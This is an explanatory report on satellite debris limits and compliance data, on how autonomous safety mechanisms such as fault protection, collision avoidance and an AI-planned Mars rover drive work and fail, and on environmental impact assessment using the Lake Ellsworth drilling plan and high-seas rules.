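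The 25-year limit on how long a dead satellite may stay in low orbit is a convention. Thin air slows satellites even hundreds of kilometres up, and they fall sooner from lower orbits, but this doesn't explain why the limit should be 25 years rather than 10 or 40. Operators usually have to spend fuel to reach a lower orbit, so any limit is a compromise between saving fuel and reducing the risk of collision. The US Federal Communications Commission and ESA allow five years, which can cut the time a dead satellite spends in the way of others by four-fifths. ESA considers the 25-year limit an important step towards slowing the growth of debris, but expects no long-term reduction from it alone. It also thinks the 90% target for disposal will have to rise to nearly 100%.

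For re-entry, engineers first work out the casualty area, the patch of ground on which surviving pieces could hit someone hard enough to cause severe injury. The usual cut-off is an impact energy of 15 joules, about that of a one-kilogram weight dropped from a metre and a half. They then multiply the area by the number of people per square metre beneath the satellite's path. For some slow disposal routes, US practice accepts a casualty area below 7 square metres in place of the probability. Averaged over the whole surface of the Earth, including the oceans, there are about 16 people per square kilometre, or 0.000016 per square metre, so the expected number of casualties is

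7 × 0.000016 ≈ 0.0001.

The calculation shows how the two US tests correspond, but the choice to accept one casualty per 10,000 re-entries is a judgement about risk.

Physics determines much more of the rule for geostationary satellites, which fly too high for air to bring them down. They have to climb out of the protected belt and stay out for at least 100 years. The IADC gives the minimum climb as

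235 km + 1,000 × *C* × *A*/*m*,

where *A*/*m* is the satellite's area in square metres divided by its mass in kilograms, and *C*, usually between 1.2 and 1.5, measures how strongly sunlight pushes on it. The first 200 kilometres take the satellite to the top of the belt. The other 35 allow for the gravity of the Sun, the Moon and the unevenly shaped Earth, which can pull it back down by that much. If *C* is 1.3 and *A*/*m* is 0.02, the satellite has to climb 261 kilometres, and an auditor can compare that number directly with the tracked orbit.

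### Making a dead satellite harmless

A satellite that no longer responds can still explode, and other objects can still hit it. Passivation, which means draining or disabling its sources of stored energy, prevents the explosion. Disposal reduces the risk of collision by taking the satellite out of busy orbits.

To passivate a satellite, operators burn or vent the leftover propellant, let out pressurised gas, disconnect the batteries from their chargers and cut the power to the spinning wheels that turn the spacecraft. If they burn the last propellant to lower the orbit, this also helps dispose of the satellite. After passivation, too little energy remains to cause an explosion, so nobody has to monitor the satellite or send it commands to prevent one.

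Energy left in spacecraft and rocket stages can cause them to break up years after launch. Half of the break-ups of the last two decades came more than five years after launch, according to ESA, and propulsion systems caused 43% of break-ups in the last ten years. Leftover propellant caused second stages of the American Delta rocket to break up until operators began burning it off in 1981.

Operators can normally passivate a satellite only if it still responds when they decide to end the mission. If it fails suddenly, it keeps its fuel and charged batteries. The IADC therefore recommends that operators check regularly for faults, and that they dispose of the satellite and passivate it if they find a dangerous fault they cannot fix. A low working orbit helps even after a sudden failure, because air drag brings the satellite down without any command. Almost 90% of satellites in constellations,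 which are fleets that work together as one system, fly low enough to come down this way within 25 years.

An outsider can check disposal much more easily than passivation. Tracking data show where a satellite is, but a satellite venting its tanks can look just like one correcting its orbit. ESA therefore leaves passivation out of its compliance statistics. To confirm passivation, an auditor needs the operator's telemetry.

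### Ten thousand satellites within the limits

Suppose a company launches 10,000 satellites into low orbit and each one just meets the limits.

- Disposal fails for one satellite in ten, which leaves 1,000 dead satellites in orbit.
- Each satellite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding during its mission, so the fleet produces 10 explosions on average.
- Each re-entry causes 0.0001 casualties on average, so the expected total is one casualty once all 10,000 satellites have come down.

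The US collision limit allows a further 10 collisions with large objects. If the re-entries are independent and none injures more than one person, an expected total of one casualty means about a 63% chance that somebody gets hurt. These totals cover only one generation of satellites. If each satellite works for five years, the company has to launch another 10,000 every five years, with the same harm likely each time.

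A single design flaw can affect every satellite in a fleet of identical satellites, so disposal might work for almost all of them or fail for thousands at once, even if engineers had estimated an average success rate of 90%. ESA's records suggest that shared flaws matter a great deal. Of the 9.8 accidental break-ups in an average year, about 1.5 produce mainly long-lived fragments. That figure falls to 0.4 when ESA excludes unexplained break-ups and those caused by shared design flaws.

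The IADC added a section on constellations in Revision 4 of its guidelines, published in January 2025. It recommends keeping enough distance between the satellites of a constellation, and between the constellation and other busy orbits. It also encourages operators to test new satellites first in low, sparsely used orbits, where a satellite that doesn't work will fall quickly and never become an obstacle at its working altitude. For large constellations, the committee says a shorter time in orbit or a higher success rate "may be necessary", and notes that many operators already limit the time to weeks or months. It also recommends that operators minimise the cumulative risk from re-entries.

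This advice could reduce the harm, but Revision 4 sets no numerical limit for a whole fleet, so an auditor can't test whether an operator has minimised the risk. The U.S. Government's standard practices define a large constellation as 100 or more satellites and call for a limit on the fleet's total casualty risk, but they don't specify the limit either. Each satellite still needs only slightly more than a 90% chance of successful disposal.

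A regulator could easily set a limit on dead satellites for a whole fleet. If it accepts *B* dead satellites in a fleet of *N*, each satellite may fail with a probability of at most *B*/*N*. A limit of 10 in a fleet of 10,000 would require disposal to succeed 99.9% of the time, while the 99% goal would leave 100 dead satellites. The US practices already set a total limit for satellites smaller than 10 centimetres on each side. The time that all those released by a mission spend in low orbit must add up to less than 100 object-years, so if a mission releases 100 of them, they have to fall within a year on average.

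The argument for limits on single satellites is that a designer can meet them without knowing what anyone else will launch. A budget for each fleet would still not limit the number of fleets. If ten companies shared a range of altitudes, a regulator would have to set a total for all of them and divide it among competitors from different countries, which the IADC has no power to do.

### What the tracking data show

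ESA judges compliance mainly from tracked orbits, because some operators might not answer its questions and others are hard to identify. It generally treats a satellite's mission as over once a full calendar year has passed without a manoeuvre, so its latest satellite figures stop at 2024. For satellites whose missions have ended since 2020, the shares that met or should meet each limit on time in low orbit are as follows.

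| Mass of satellite | Within 25 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99% | 92% |
| 10 to 100 kg | 88% | 67% |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 92% | 88% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 57% | 40% |

Nearly all the satellites under 100 kilograms that complied did so because they flew low, without any action by their operators at the end of the mission. The heaviest satellites comply least often, and they can also produce the most fragments in a collision.

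Compliance is much lower among satellites that operated too high for drag to clear them in time. Over the last decade, operators brought between 5% and 85% of these satellites within the 25-year limit each year, and between 5% and 65% within the five-year limit. The trend is upwards, partly because constellation operators have been retiring many satellites.

Rocket stages have a better record. Among stages left in orbits too high to clear naturally, 45% to 90% a year have met the 25-year limit in the current decade, and 30% to 80% met the five-year limit over the last decade. Much of the improvement comes from operators steering stages into the atmosphere soon after launch, a practice that grew from 10% to more than 65% in ten years. Near geostationary orbit, 70% to 90% of satellites cleared the protected belt in most years.

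These figures are partly forecasts. A satellite that ended its mission in 2024 complies with the 25-year limit if ESA's model predicts that it will fall by 2049. Solar activity makes such predictions uncertain, because high activity increases drag in the upper atmosphere. ESA calculates the fall for different starting points in the 11-year solar cycle and usually takes the median. ESA's compliance rates for past years can change from one edition of the report to the next.

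### Debris growth without new launches

ESA counted 44,964 known objects in orbit at the end of 2025, including 16,946 working or dead satellites. To see how the number in low orbit might change, it runs 100 simulations of the next 200 years for each scenario, because chance affects which objects collide.

ESA ran two scenarios from the objects in orbit on 1 January 2025 and planned an update for later in 2026. In the first, nobody launches anything after 2025 and explosions die out over 18 years. The amount of debris still grows, because old satellites and rocket stages keep colliding and creating fragments. In the second, launches continue much as they do now. ESA assumes that disposal works for 70% of rocket stages, for 15% of satellites outside constellations and, where it has no better information, for 90% of constellation satellites. The rate of collisions then rises exponentially.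 The first result is the stronger evidence that limits on new satellites cannot stop the growth by themselves, because the second depends on guesses about two centuries of launches.

ESA also measures the total harm. For each object, it multiplies the chance of a catastrophic collision by the danger the fragments would pose to working satellites, then adds up the results. Its baseline is a future with the launch traffic of 2014 and 90% success in meeting the 25-year limit. If present behaviour continues, the total will be four times as high as in that baseline. ESA acknowledges that any such target is subjective and compares it to the 1.5°C limit on global warming.

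Dead objects account for 96% of the present danger, and spent rocket stages alone for 65%. The calculation favors active satellites by assuming that 90% of them will complete their disposal. Even so, most of the danger comes from machines that operators can no longer command, so reducing it would mean sending other spacecraft to remove them.

### Stricter rules in Europe

Under the standard that ESA introduced in 2023 as part of its Zero Debris approach, a satellite or rocket stage must leave low orbit in less than five years. Its total chance of hitting an object larger than a centimetre, from the end of its life until re-entry, must also stay below 1 in 1,000. This second condition ties the time limit to the danger. The chance of a collision is roughly

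*P* = *F* × *A* × *T*,

where *F* is the number of debris objects that cross each square metre in a year, *A* is the satellite's area and *T* is the number of years. If *F* is 0.00001, a satellite of 20 square metres reaches the limit in five years and one of 40 square metres in two and a half. The larger satellite therefore has to come down sooner, which a fixed number of years would not require.

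The standard binds only ESA's own projects. *SDM compliance evolution*, an ESA presentation on the move to zero debris, reports a high level of alignment for 57% of the missions ESA contributes to, based on reviews up to January 2026. ESA aims to update its policy and requirements by 2030.

The EU Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2025, would turn debris rules into law across the European Union. *Sustainability in Orbit*, an analysis by the law firm eh.at, reports that a compromise text of March 2026 tightened reporting duties and added environmental safeguards for the end of a spacecraft's life. In May, the US Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* listed open issues including the law's scope, its governance and exemptions for dual-use satellites, which have both civil and military uses. Andrius Kubilius, the EU commissioner for space, argued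 that dual-use satellites create the same debris risk as any others and need the same technical rules, according to Agence Europe's *Member States note progress on Space Act*.

In November 2026 the European Parliament's industry committee backed the Act by 72 votes to 1 and supported opening negotiations with the member states. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026) explains that foreign operators could enter the EU market if the EU judged their home countries' rules comparable. The committee wants each such decision to expire after four years, renewable for one year. Requiring comparable rules would give the EU influence over satellites that its members do not license. In early December, however, EU governments rejected a third rewrite of the proposal (SatNews, *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act*, 2026),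 which left the Act without an agreed text.

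## What a machine does when no one can intervene

US practice requires a satellite to keep its chance of a collision below 1 in 1,000. In a busy orbit, it can do this only by moving aside when something comes close, and it may have to move while out of contact. Engineers build such limits into a machine as a measurement, a threshold and a response that starts when the measurement crosses the threshold. This mechanism can fail because the measurement is wrong or because the response doesn't suit the situation.

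### Fault protection and safe mode

Fault protection is software that compares a spacecraft's readings, such as battery voltage, temperature and orientation, with stored limits. It usually waits for several bad readings in a row, so that one faulty reading doesn't set it off. It then tries a small remedy, such as switching to a spare part. If that doesn't help, the spacecraft enters safe mode, a simple, stable state in which it turns off whatever it can do without, according to Smithsonian magazine's *NASA to resume search for missing Mars orbiter*. It normally also points its solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions.

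Safe mode gives people time to fix a problem. NASA's Mars orbiter MAVEN spent three months in safe mode in 2022 because of trouble with the units that keep it facing the right way, the science journalist Meghan Bartels reports. Its team eventually sent it a new program for keeping it stable.

But a spacecraft can wait for help only as long as it has power, and it usually needs to control its pointing to get power. Lunar Trailblazer, a $72 million NASA probe meant to map water on the Moon, stopped communicating a day after its launch in February 2025. Its pointing software had turned the solar panels 180 degrees away from the Sun, according to review board findings that NPR (2026) obtained through a freedom of information request. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) attributes the loss to this fault together with "many erroneous on-board fault management actions",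 so software meant to protect the probe contributed to its loss. The board thought that "any single anomaly could have been recoverable given enough time", according to Gizmodo's *The stupidest glitch imaginable killed a 72 million lunar mission*.

MAVEN was lost in December 2025. It passed behind Mars with every subsystem working normally and came out in safe mode, the state its designers intended for emergencies. But it was rotating unusually fast, at about 2.7 turns a minute according to *'Best. Mars. Mission. Ever.' Scientists hail MAVEN's legacy*, and safe mode could not keep the spacecraft powered while it spun. NASA's review board concluded that the rotation had led the batteries to drain, which cut off the radio. The board's preliminary findings gave no root cause.

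### The command-loss timer

Fault protection may miss a broken radio receiver, because a failed receiver looks much like a working one that nobody is sending signals to. Spacecraft therefore carry a command-loss timer, which counts the time since the last valid command. If the count reaches its limit, often several days, the spacecraft responds as if its radio has probably failed. It switches to the backup receiver, tries another antenna or turns to face Earth, and works through the combinations until a command gets through.

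The timer responds the same way to a broken receiver and a silent ground station. In April 1978, controllers neglected to send Voyager 2 any commands for about a week. The timer switched the probe to its backup receiver, which turned out to have a fault, and the main receiver failed permanently soon after it came back on. Voyager 2 has relied on the faulty backup ever since.

A short limit causes false alarms of this kind, but a long one delays recovery when a spacecraft really can't receive commands. The limit also has to allow for planned breaks in contact. A Mars probe with a seven-day timer would start switching receivers during the two weeks when the Sun blocks the signal, unless its team extended the limit beforehand. Engineers could also make the timer start disposal, so that a satellite nobody can reach would leave its orbit by itself, but a long failure on the ground could then end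 a healthy mission.

### Keep-out zones

A keep-out zone is an area or volume that a machine must not enter. It is one of the easiest limits to specify, because it consists of coordinates. The machine estimates its position, predicts its path and rejects any plan that crosses the boundary.

SpaceX sets such a zone around crewed space stations for the satellites of its Starlink internet service, as SpaceX's *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* (2022) explains. The zone is an ellipsoid that moves with the station and extends 5 kilometres above and below it, 1,000 kilometres ahead and behind, and 40 kilometres to each side. A satellite is inside if

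(*x*/5)² + (*y*/1,000)² + (*z*/40)² < 1,

where *x*, *y* and *z* are its distances from the station in those three directions, in kilometres. A satellite 4 kilometres above the station and 500 ahead of it scores 0.89 and is inside. At 900 kilometres ahead it scores 1.45 and is outside. The zone is so long because small errors in speed or air drag build up along the orbit, and an object in low orbit covers 1,000 kilometres in little more than two minutes.

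SpaceX plans a satellite's climb several weeks ahead to avoid the zone, and adds margins because such long forecasts are inaccurate. If the quickest route would cross the zone, the satellite starts its climb on another day. In the company's example, starting a day early adds about 0.6 days to the journey, while starting a day late adds 22 days, so planners prefer to start early.

A keep-out zone works only if the machine's position estimate is accurate. A rover whose estimate has drifted by 20 metres can drive 20 metres into the zone while its log records that it stayed outside. An auditor would need an independent measurement, such as a picture from orbit, to detect the error.

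### Flight termination and underwater aborts

A rocket that goes off course can reach a populated area within seconds. Safety officers used to watch each launch on radar and, if the rocket strayed, send a radio signal to destroy it. With autonomous flight termination, a computer on the rocket makes that decision. It uses satellite navigation and motion sensors to track the rocket's position and speed, and continually calculates where the rocket would fall if its engines stopped at that moment. If this impact point crosses a line that engineers loaded before launch, or the rocket breaks another stored rule, the computer shuts down the engines or fires charges that split the tanks. Late in the climb, the impact point moves across the ground much faster than the rocket travels, which leaves a person very little time to react.

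The device must never fire by mistake, since that would destroy a healthy rocket. Under the IADC guidelines, designers should make sure that stray commands, heat or radio interference cannot set off a self-destruct system. The device must also destroy the rocket when it does fire. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the computer correctly set off the charges, but they were too weak and the rocket held together for about 40 seconds more.

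An underwater vehicle that works without a cable needs a way to end its dive by itself. Its computer checks for leaks, low batteries, excessive depth and a mission that has run too long. If it detects any of these, the vehicle drops a heavy weight, floats up and switches on a beacon. Some designs hold the weight with an electromagnet, which releases it if the power fails, so the vehicle rises even if its computer has failed. The abort has the small side effect of leaving a lump of metal on the seabed. The vehicle may still not surface if it is tangled or has taken on more water than the lost weight can offset.

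### Automatic collision avoidance

Satellites use the most elaborate of these devices, because an operator has to predict a collision hours or days ahead from uncertain data. Operators first share their satellites' predicted paths with a screening service, which compares them with one another and with the catalogue of tracked debris. The service sends a warning when two objects will pass close to each other.

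The next step turns the warning into a collision probability. Suppose the best prediction is that two objects will miss by a distance *d*, that the typical error of the prediction is *σ* in each direction across their path, and that they would touch if their centres came within *R*. If *R* is much smaller than *σ*, the probability is roughly

*P* = (*R*² / 2*σ*²) × exp(−*d*² / 2*σ*²).

The first factor is the chance of a collision if the best prediction is a direct hit. The second lowers that chance as the predicted miss distance grows. With *R* = 10 metres and *σ* = 100 metres, the first factor is 0.005, and a predicted miss of 280 metres gives a collision probability of about 1 in 10,000.

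The usual threshold for moving a satellite is a collision probability of 1 in 10,000. It appears in *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators* (2026), a voluntary code facilitated by the American aerospace society AIAA and signed by Amazon Leo, Eutelsat, Iridium and SpaceX. Under the code, an operator should act if the probability is still above that threshold at the last moment when it can commit to a manoeuvre, and if the data are good enough to act on. It should consider a threshold of 1 in 100,000 if a collision would produce more than 50 fragments. The manoeuvre should reduce the probability to about 3 in a million, which in the example means increasing the miss distance to about 385 metres.

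Before moving a spacecraft, the operator checks the new path for other conflicts. AIAA says a typical check covers the 48 hours after the original close approach. A new high-risk encounter in that period rules out the manoeuvre, unless the operator is willing to move the spacecraft again.

SpaceX uses a threshold of 3 in 10 million, which is more than 300 times stricter than 1 in 10,000. In the example, its satellite would move for any predicted miss below about 440 metres instead of 280. If close approaches are spread evenly over that area, the stricter threshold requires only about two and a half times as many manoeuvres. Suppose a large fleet's satellites do not manoeuvre for 200,000 encounters in half a year. The fleet could expect 20 collisions if each encounter had a collision probability just below 1 in 10,000, but only 0.06 if each were just below 3 in 10 million.

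Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, according to SpaceX's (2026) report to the Federal Communications Commission. The older generation made 65,137 of them, about 36 a year per satellite, and the newer generation made 142,015, about 46 a year per satellite. Of the total, 1,809 were to avoid a single Chinese satellite. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* gives the total for the previous six months as 148,696.

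These maneuver counts are a poor measure of danger because they depend on the threshold for maneuvering as well as on the traffic. De Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* made this point about an earlier report, which covered a period when the company had lowered its threshold. An auditor can learn more from the 22 cases in the latest report in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended.

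| Cause of the failure | Older satellites | Newer satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 1 | 11 |
| Newly launched object without adequate screening or path predictions | 3 | 2 |
| Poor or missing path data from another operator | 1 | 1 |
| Outage of the website that passes on warnings | 1 | 2 |

The company attributes all 22 failures to late or bad information about the other object, and none to the software that decides when to move. Bad information can make a dangerous approach look safe. If *σ* in the formula is 10 kilometres instead of 100 metres, the first factor falls to 5 in 10 million, so even a predicted direct hit gets a probability far below 1 in 10,000. An operator that looked only at that threshold would not manoeuvre. AIAA therefore tells operators to examine the quality of the data behind each warning.

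### Who moves, and who decides

In late 2025 a Starlink satellite was due to pass another company's satellite at a safe distance of about 9,000 metres. Five hours before the encounter, the other satellite changed course without notice, and the predicted distance between them fell to about 60 metres. The Starlink satellite responded within an hour of the detection, according to SpaceX's *Stargaze*, which describes the company's new tracking system. SpaceX argues that the satellite might not have avoided a collision if it had needed human approval. The company is promoting its own product, but its claim is supported by the fact that conventional screening alone takes several hours.

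Oktenli (2026) argues in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* that a probability threshold alone should not decide whether a satellite moves. Software that maneuvers whenever the probability is high enough treats an estimate as sufficient grounds to act. Two encounters with the same probability may call for different responses if one rests on old data or involves a crewed station. Because requiring a person to approve every small correction could itself be dangerous at this scale, Oktenli would let satellites make small, reversible moves within preset limits. He would require stronger evidence or fresh human approval for larger moves, and narrow the machine's authority as its data get worse.

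The late-2025 case is hard for this proposal because the data changed suddenly and time was short. Oktenli answers that the satellite may still carry out the safest response already authorised for poor data. That works only if engineers chose the response beforehand and it is in fact safe.

A manoeuvre that is safe by itself can become dangerous when the other satellite also steers itself. If two satellites receive the same warning and both climb by 500 metres, they remain as close as before. If each waits for the other, neither moves. Operators therefore need rules about which satellite moves. NASA and SpaceX have agreed that Starlink satellites will move and NASA's will stay on course unless SpaceX tells the agency otherwise. When another company's satellite crosses a Starlink orbit, SpaceX usually divides the responsibility by time. The crossing satellite acts early, and the Starlink satellite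 may still move shortly before the encounter if the risk remains.

Rules of this kind still tend to depend on calls and emails between control rooms. In an experiment called Starling 1.5, NASA tested a faster method with a small group of satellites that orbit at Starlink's altitude. SpaceX built an online service where an operator submits a planned path, receives any warnings quickly and formally accepts responsibility for moving. NASA accepted responsibility for one close approach, and its satellite then planned and carried out the manoeuvre by itself. This success shows that the method can work between two cooperating operators, but it doesn't help with operators that share no information. SpaceX reports that Chinese and Russian operators often provide neither predicted paths nor contact details.

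### The AI-planned drives on Mars

All the devices described so far follow rules that engineers wrote. In the Perseverance drives of December 2025, a generative AI model, Anthropic's Claude, planned the route before older safeguards came into play. JPL says the model first identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other hazards. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, it wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language, built the path from ten-metre segments, and then criticised and revised its work.

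The test on the virtual rover was meant to check that these commands were fully compatible with the flight software. The simulation also projected the rover's positions and checked for hazards along the route. Engineers then reviewed the route and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level images showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images the model had been given, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. According to JPL, Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

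On Mars, the rover's older navigation software still steered around obstacles between waypoints. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes a tool that planners can later use to reconstruct why the software chose one path over another. The model's output was a script, so engineers could check it like any other, regardless of how the model had produced it.

The drives are good evidence that a model can plan a usable route. They are weaker evidence that its routes would be safe without the checks, because there were only two drives and people corrected both plans as needed. A simulation can also detect only the hazards in its terrain data, and the corridor shows how much those data matter.

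### When stopping does harm

The Perseverance rover can stop if something looks wrong, because a parked rover does no further damage. Stopping suits many machines on solid ground, including an AI-run nodule collector on the seabed. Elsewhere, stopping can cause the harm that the limit was meant to prevent.

A satellite that fails in a crowded orbit keeps moving but can no longer steer away from other objects. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) asks operators to announce when a satellite loses the ability to manoeuvre, so that others know they will have to move instead. SpaceX reported four such failures among its satellites between late March and mid-June 2026. One came down within 22 days, while another, at an altitude of about 460 kilometres, was expected to take almost ten months.

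The safe state for a satellite is out of orbit, and the operator has to begin the descent while the satellite still works. SpaceX retires satellites when long-term trends suggest that their hardware may fail. In the six months to May 2026 it began bringing down hundreds, many of which had worked for less than five years. The company accepts that most might never have failed. It also releases new satellites low, as the IADC recommends, and generally below the crewed stations, so that any that don't work on release won't cross a station's orbit as they fall.

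Whether a machine can stop safely can depend on timing as much as location. A probe arriving at a planet has to fire its engine for several minutes to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. If it enters safe mode halfway through, it flies past. In December 2010, a fault disturbed the pointing of the Japanese probe Akatsuki as it arrived at Venus. The probe shut down its engine early, missed the planet and had to wait five years for a second chance. For such manoeuvres, engineers often program a spacecraft to switch to backup equipment and finish the burn, even after a fault that would normally trigger safe mode.

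In open water, an underwater vehicle that aborts its dive by dropping a weight rises to the surface, where a ship can find it. Under an ice shelf, the same response pins the vehicle against the ice, where it cannot receive satellite navigation signals and no ship can reach it. The British vehicle Autosub2 was lost beneath Antarctica's Fimbul Ice Shelf in 2005. A vehicle working under ice needs a different response to most faults, such as turning back along its known route to open water, and enough spare battery to make that trip from the farthest point of its dive. Its designers also have to disable the automatic weight drop while the vehicle is under the ice and restore it when the vehicle comes out, which adds another decision that depends on the vehicle's estimate of its position.

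## Environmental impact assessment before approval

Environmental impact assessment requires a forecast of a whole project's effects before approval. Engineers make a similar forecast when they program a vehicle to turn back under an ice shelf, since they must first work out what would happen if it surfaced there. The United States made these assessments a legal requirement in 1970, and most countries have since adopted some version of them.

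A British plan to drill into Lake Ellsworth, which lies under about three kilometres of Antarctic ice, illustrates each step. A group of universities and research institutes wanted to melt a hole down to the lake, lower a probe on a cable and bring back water and mud. They hoped to find microbes and evidence of when the West Antarctic ice sheet last collapsed. *Proposed Exploration of Subglacial Lake Ellsworth Antarctica* (Lake Ellsworth Consortium, 2011) predicted the work's effects on the lake and the ice around it.

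### From screening to the baseline

The first step, screening, determines how much study a project needs. *Annex I to the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, adopted in 1991, sets the test for Antarctica. An activity with "less than a minor or transitory impact" may "proceed forthwith". If the impact may be minor or transitory, the operator writes a short initial evaluation. If it is likely to be greater, the operator must write a comprehensive environmental evaluation, the Antarctic form of an environmental impact statement (EIS), which reports the predicted effects and the planned safeguards and monitoring.

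The consortium expected the impact to be less than minor or transitory. It still wrote a comprehensive evaluation because it could not rule out a larger impact, and because American scientific advisers had recommended such an evaluation for every project that enters a lake beneath the ice.

Scoping then determines which effects the assessment will cover. The Lake Ellsworth assessment covered greenhouse gases, spilled fuel, lost equipment and litter, but the consortium gave most attention to the risk of carrying microbes into the lake. It also considered whether dissolved gas could burst up the borehole and whether contamination could spread to other water under the ice.

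For the baseline study, teams surveyed the site with radar and seismic equipment over two field seasons and found a lake 12 kilometres long, 3 kilometres wide and up to 160 metres deep. The Antarctic protocol requires operators to plan activities on the basis of "information sufficient to allow prior assessments" of their impacts (quoted in Tarasenko, 2009, *Environmental impact assessment in Antarctica*). No such information existed for the lake's microbes, because nobody knew what lived there and the only way to find out was to drill, which might contaminate the lake.

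### Predicting and reducing the damage

The consortium could calculate some effects in advance. It expected one type of cargo aircraft to burn 347,000 litres of fuel on supply flights, and each litre to produce about 3.02 kilograms of greenhouse gases, measured as carbon dioxide equivalent. Those flights would therefore account for about 1,050 of the project's 1,745 tonnes of emissions.

The consortium had no comparable method for contamination and relied on professional judgement. Its summary table gave contamination of the lake a "medium" probability and a significance of "low to high". On the consortium's scale, "low" meant less than minor or transitory and "high" meant more than minor or transitory. The overall conclusion of a less than minor or transitory impact matched the low end of this range, although the consortium acknowledged a risk of greater effects. A team sending a spacecraft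 to an icy moon would have had to show that the probability of contamination was below 1 in 10,000. The Antarctic rules set no such figure, so a reviewer could dispute the "low" rating but had no number to check.

An assessment also has to compare alternatives. Mechanical ice drills need antifreeze, usually kerosene, which could leak into the lake. A thermoprobe, which melts its way down while unwinding a cable, would probably have stayed there permanently and returned no samples. Cancelling the project would have avoided all the effects, but the consortium rejected any option that protected the lake less well or failed to meet the project's scientific goals, and the second criterion ruled out cancellation.

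To reduce the risk, the team planned to drill with meltwater heated to 90°C, filtered and exposed to ultraviolet light. It set a target of no measurable microbes on equipment that would touch the lake. As with a spore limit, whether equipment meets this target depends on how sensitive the test is. The team's preferred treatment, hydrogen peroxide vapour, typically reduces the number of microbes by a factor of a million. If a part started with 10 million, about 10 would survive, perhaps too few to detect.

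Technicians would test the equipment in Britain and then treat it once more. They would not test it again on the ice, because opening the sealed containers could contaminate it and the analysis would take too long. Laboratories in Britain would examine samples of the drilling water after the expedition. An auditor therefore could not learn whether the safeguards had worked until the probe had been in the lake.

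### Consultation, decision and follow-up

The *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1991) requires the government responsible for a comprehensive evaluation to publish a draft and give other treaty members 90 days to comment. The members must also have a chance to consider the draft at their regular meeting, though this requirement can delay a decision by no more than 15 months. They can't veto the project, but they can put pressure on each other. According to Shibata, an international lawyer, China presented its draft evaluation for a sixth Antarctic station in June 2025, at a meeting where controversies arose from differing interpretations of the agreed law.

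The decision on Lake Ellsworth belonged to the British Foreign Office, which issues permits under a 1994 statute. The consortium promised to report its emissions, waste and spills to the Foreign Office by December 2013. It also said it would welcome an inspection by another treaty member, if transport was available.

Early on 25 December 2012, the team stopped drilling. The main borehole had failed to connect with a cavity in the ice that the drill needed for its water supply. Nobody reached the lake, so the prediction about its microbes remains untested.

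Chinese drilling at another lake may soon test this kind of prediction. In February 2026, engineers used hot water to drill 3,413 metres into the ice at Lake Qilin, breaking the previous record of 2,540 metres (Li, *China's polar ice drilling breaks record*, 2026). An expedition that left on 7 November is to continue the drilling and take samples from a lake under the ice (Xinhua, *China kicks off 43rd Antarctic scientific expedition*, 2026).

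### How the wording of a screening test lets projects through

A project that falls below a screening threshold gets little or no study, so the exact wording of the test matters a great deal. The agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, which came into force on 17 January 2026, covers the high seas and the deep seabed. It applies two tests in sequence. US law uses the word "significant" in its test.

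| Rules | What triggers a first look | What triggers a full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic protocol | An impact that may be minor or transitory | An impact likely to be more than minor or transitory |
| Biodiversity agreement | An effect that may be more than minor or transitory, or that is unknown or poorly understood | Reasonable grounds to believe the activity may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes |
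| US statute | A federal action outside the categories that agencies have excluded | A reasonably foreseeable significant effect on the human environment |

Suppose a robot would flatten a patch of seabed that would take several years to recover, and reviewers agree that the effect is more than minor and transitory but not significant. In Antarctica, the operator would have to write a comprehensive evaluation. On the high seas, the responsible state could end its assessment after screening. Under US law, the agency could write a shorter assessment and record a finding of no significant impact.

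The phrase "more than minor or transitory" is ambiguous, because it could mean exceeding both limits or just one. A fuel spill that kills thousands of birds but leaves no trace after a year is more than minor, but it is transitory. A small sensor that stays in a lake for centuries has a minor impact that is more than transitory. Each needs a comprehensive evaluation only if exceeding one limit is enough.

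A negotiating draft from the United Nations (2019) presented the biodiversity agreement's two tests as alternative triggers for an assessment. One was "more than a minor or transitory effect", and the other was "substantial pollution" or "significant and harmful changes". Negotiators kept both but used the lower one only for screening. They also required screening when an activity's effects are unknown. This rule resembles COSPAR's strict default for icy worlds, but it is weaker because a full assessment still requires reasonable grounds for expecting serious harm.

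The state that controls the activity applies both tests and makes the final decision, according to a brief on the agreement by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN, 2026). If the state decides to proceed, it must publish its decision and conditions. If it decides that no assessment is needed, it must publish that too. Other members then have 40 days to register concerns, and a scientific body may make recommendations (Centre for International Law, *2023 BBNJ Agreement*, 2023), but the state still makes the decision. The agreement leaves the scientific body to draft guidelines on when an activity crosses the thresholds. A conference of the members, which must first meet by January 2027, would then adopt them.

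A project's location can also exempt it from assessment. Negotiators disagreed about whether the rules should cover only activities on the high seas or any activity that affects them. The High Seas Alliance analysed this choice while the text was still in draft. Under the final agreement, a state must also assess activities in its own waters if they may cause serious harm beyond them, but it may use its national procedure. The US statute applies only to projects that the federal government builds, funds or approves, so a purely private project that needs no federal permit is exempt, however much damage it does.

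A developer can also bring a project below a threshold by promising safeguards. US agencies may count such promises when they decide that a project will have no significant effect, so the decision is sound only if the developer keeps them. Small projects can each fall below the threshold too. If each of 50 developments destroys one hectare of a 100-hectare seagrass meadow, none may look significant, but together they destroy half of it. US regulators removed the duty to study such cumulative effects in 2020, restored it in 2022 and rescinded the rules containing it in 2025.

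### What the law requires

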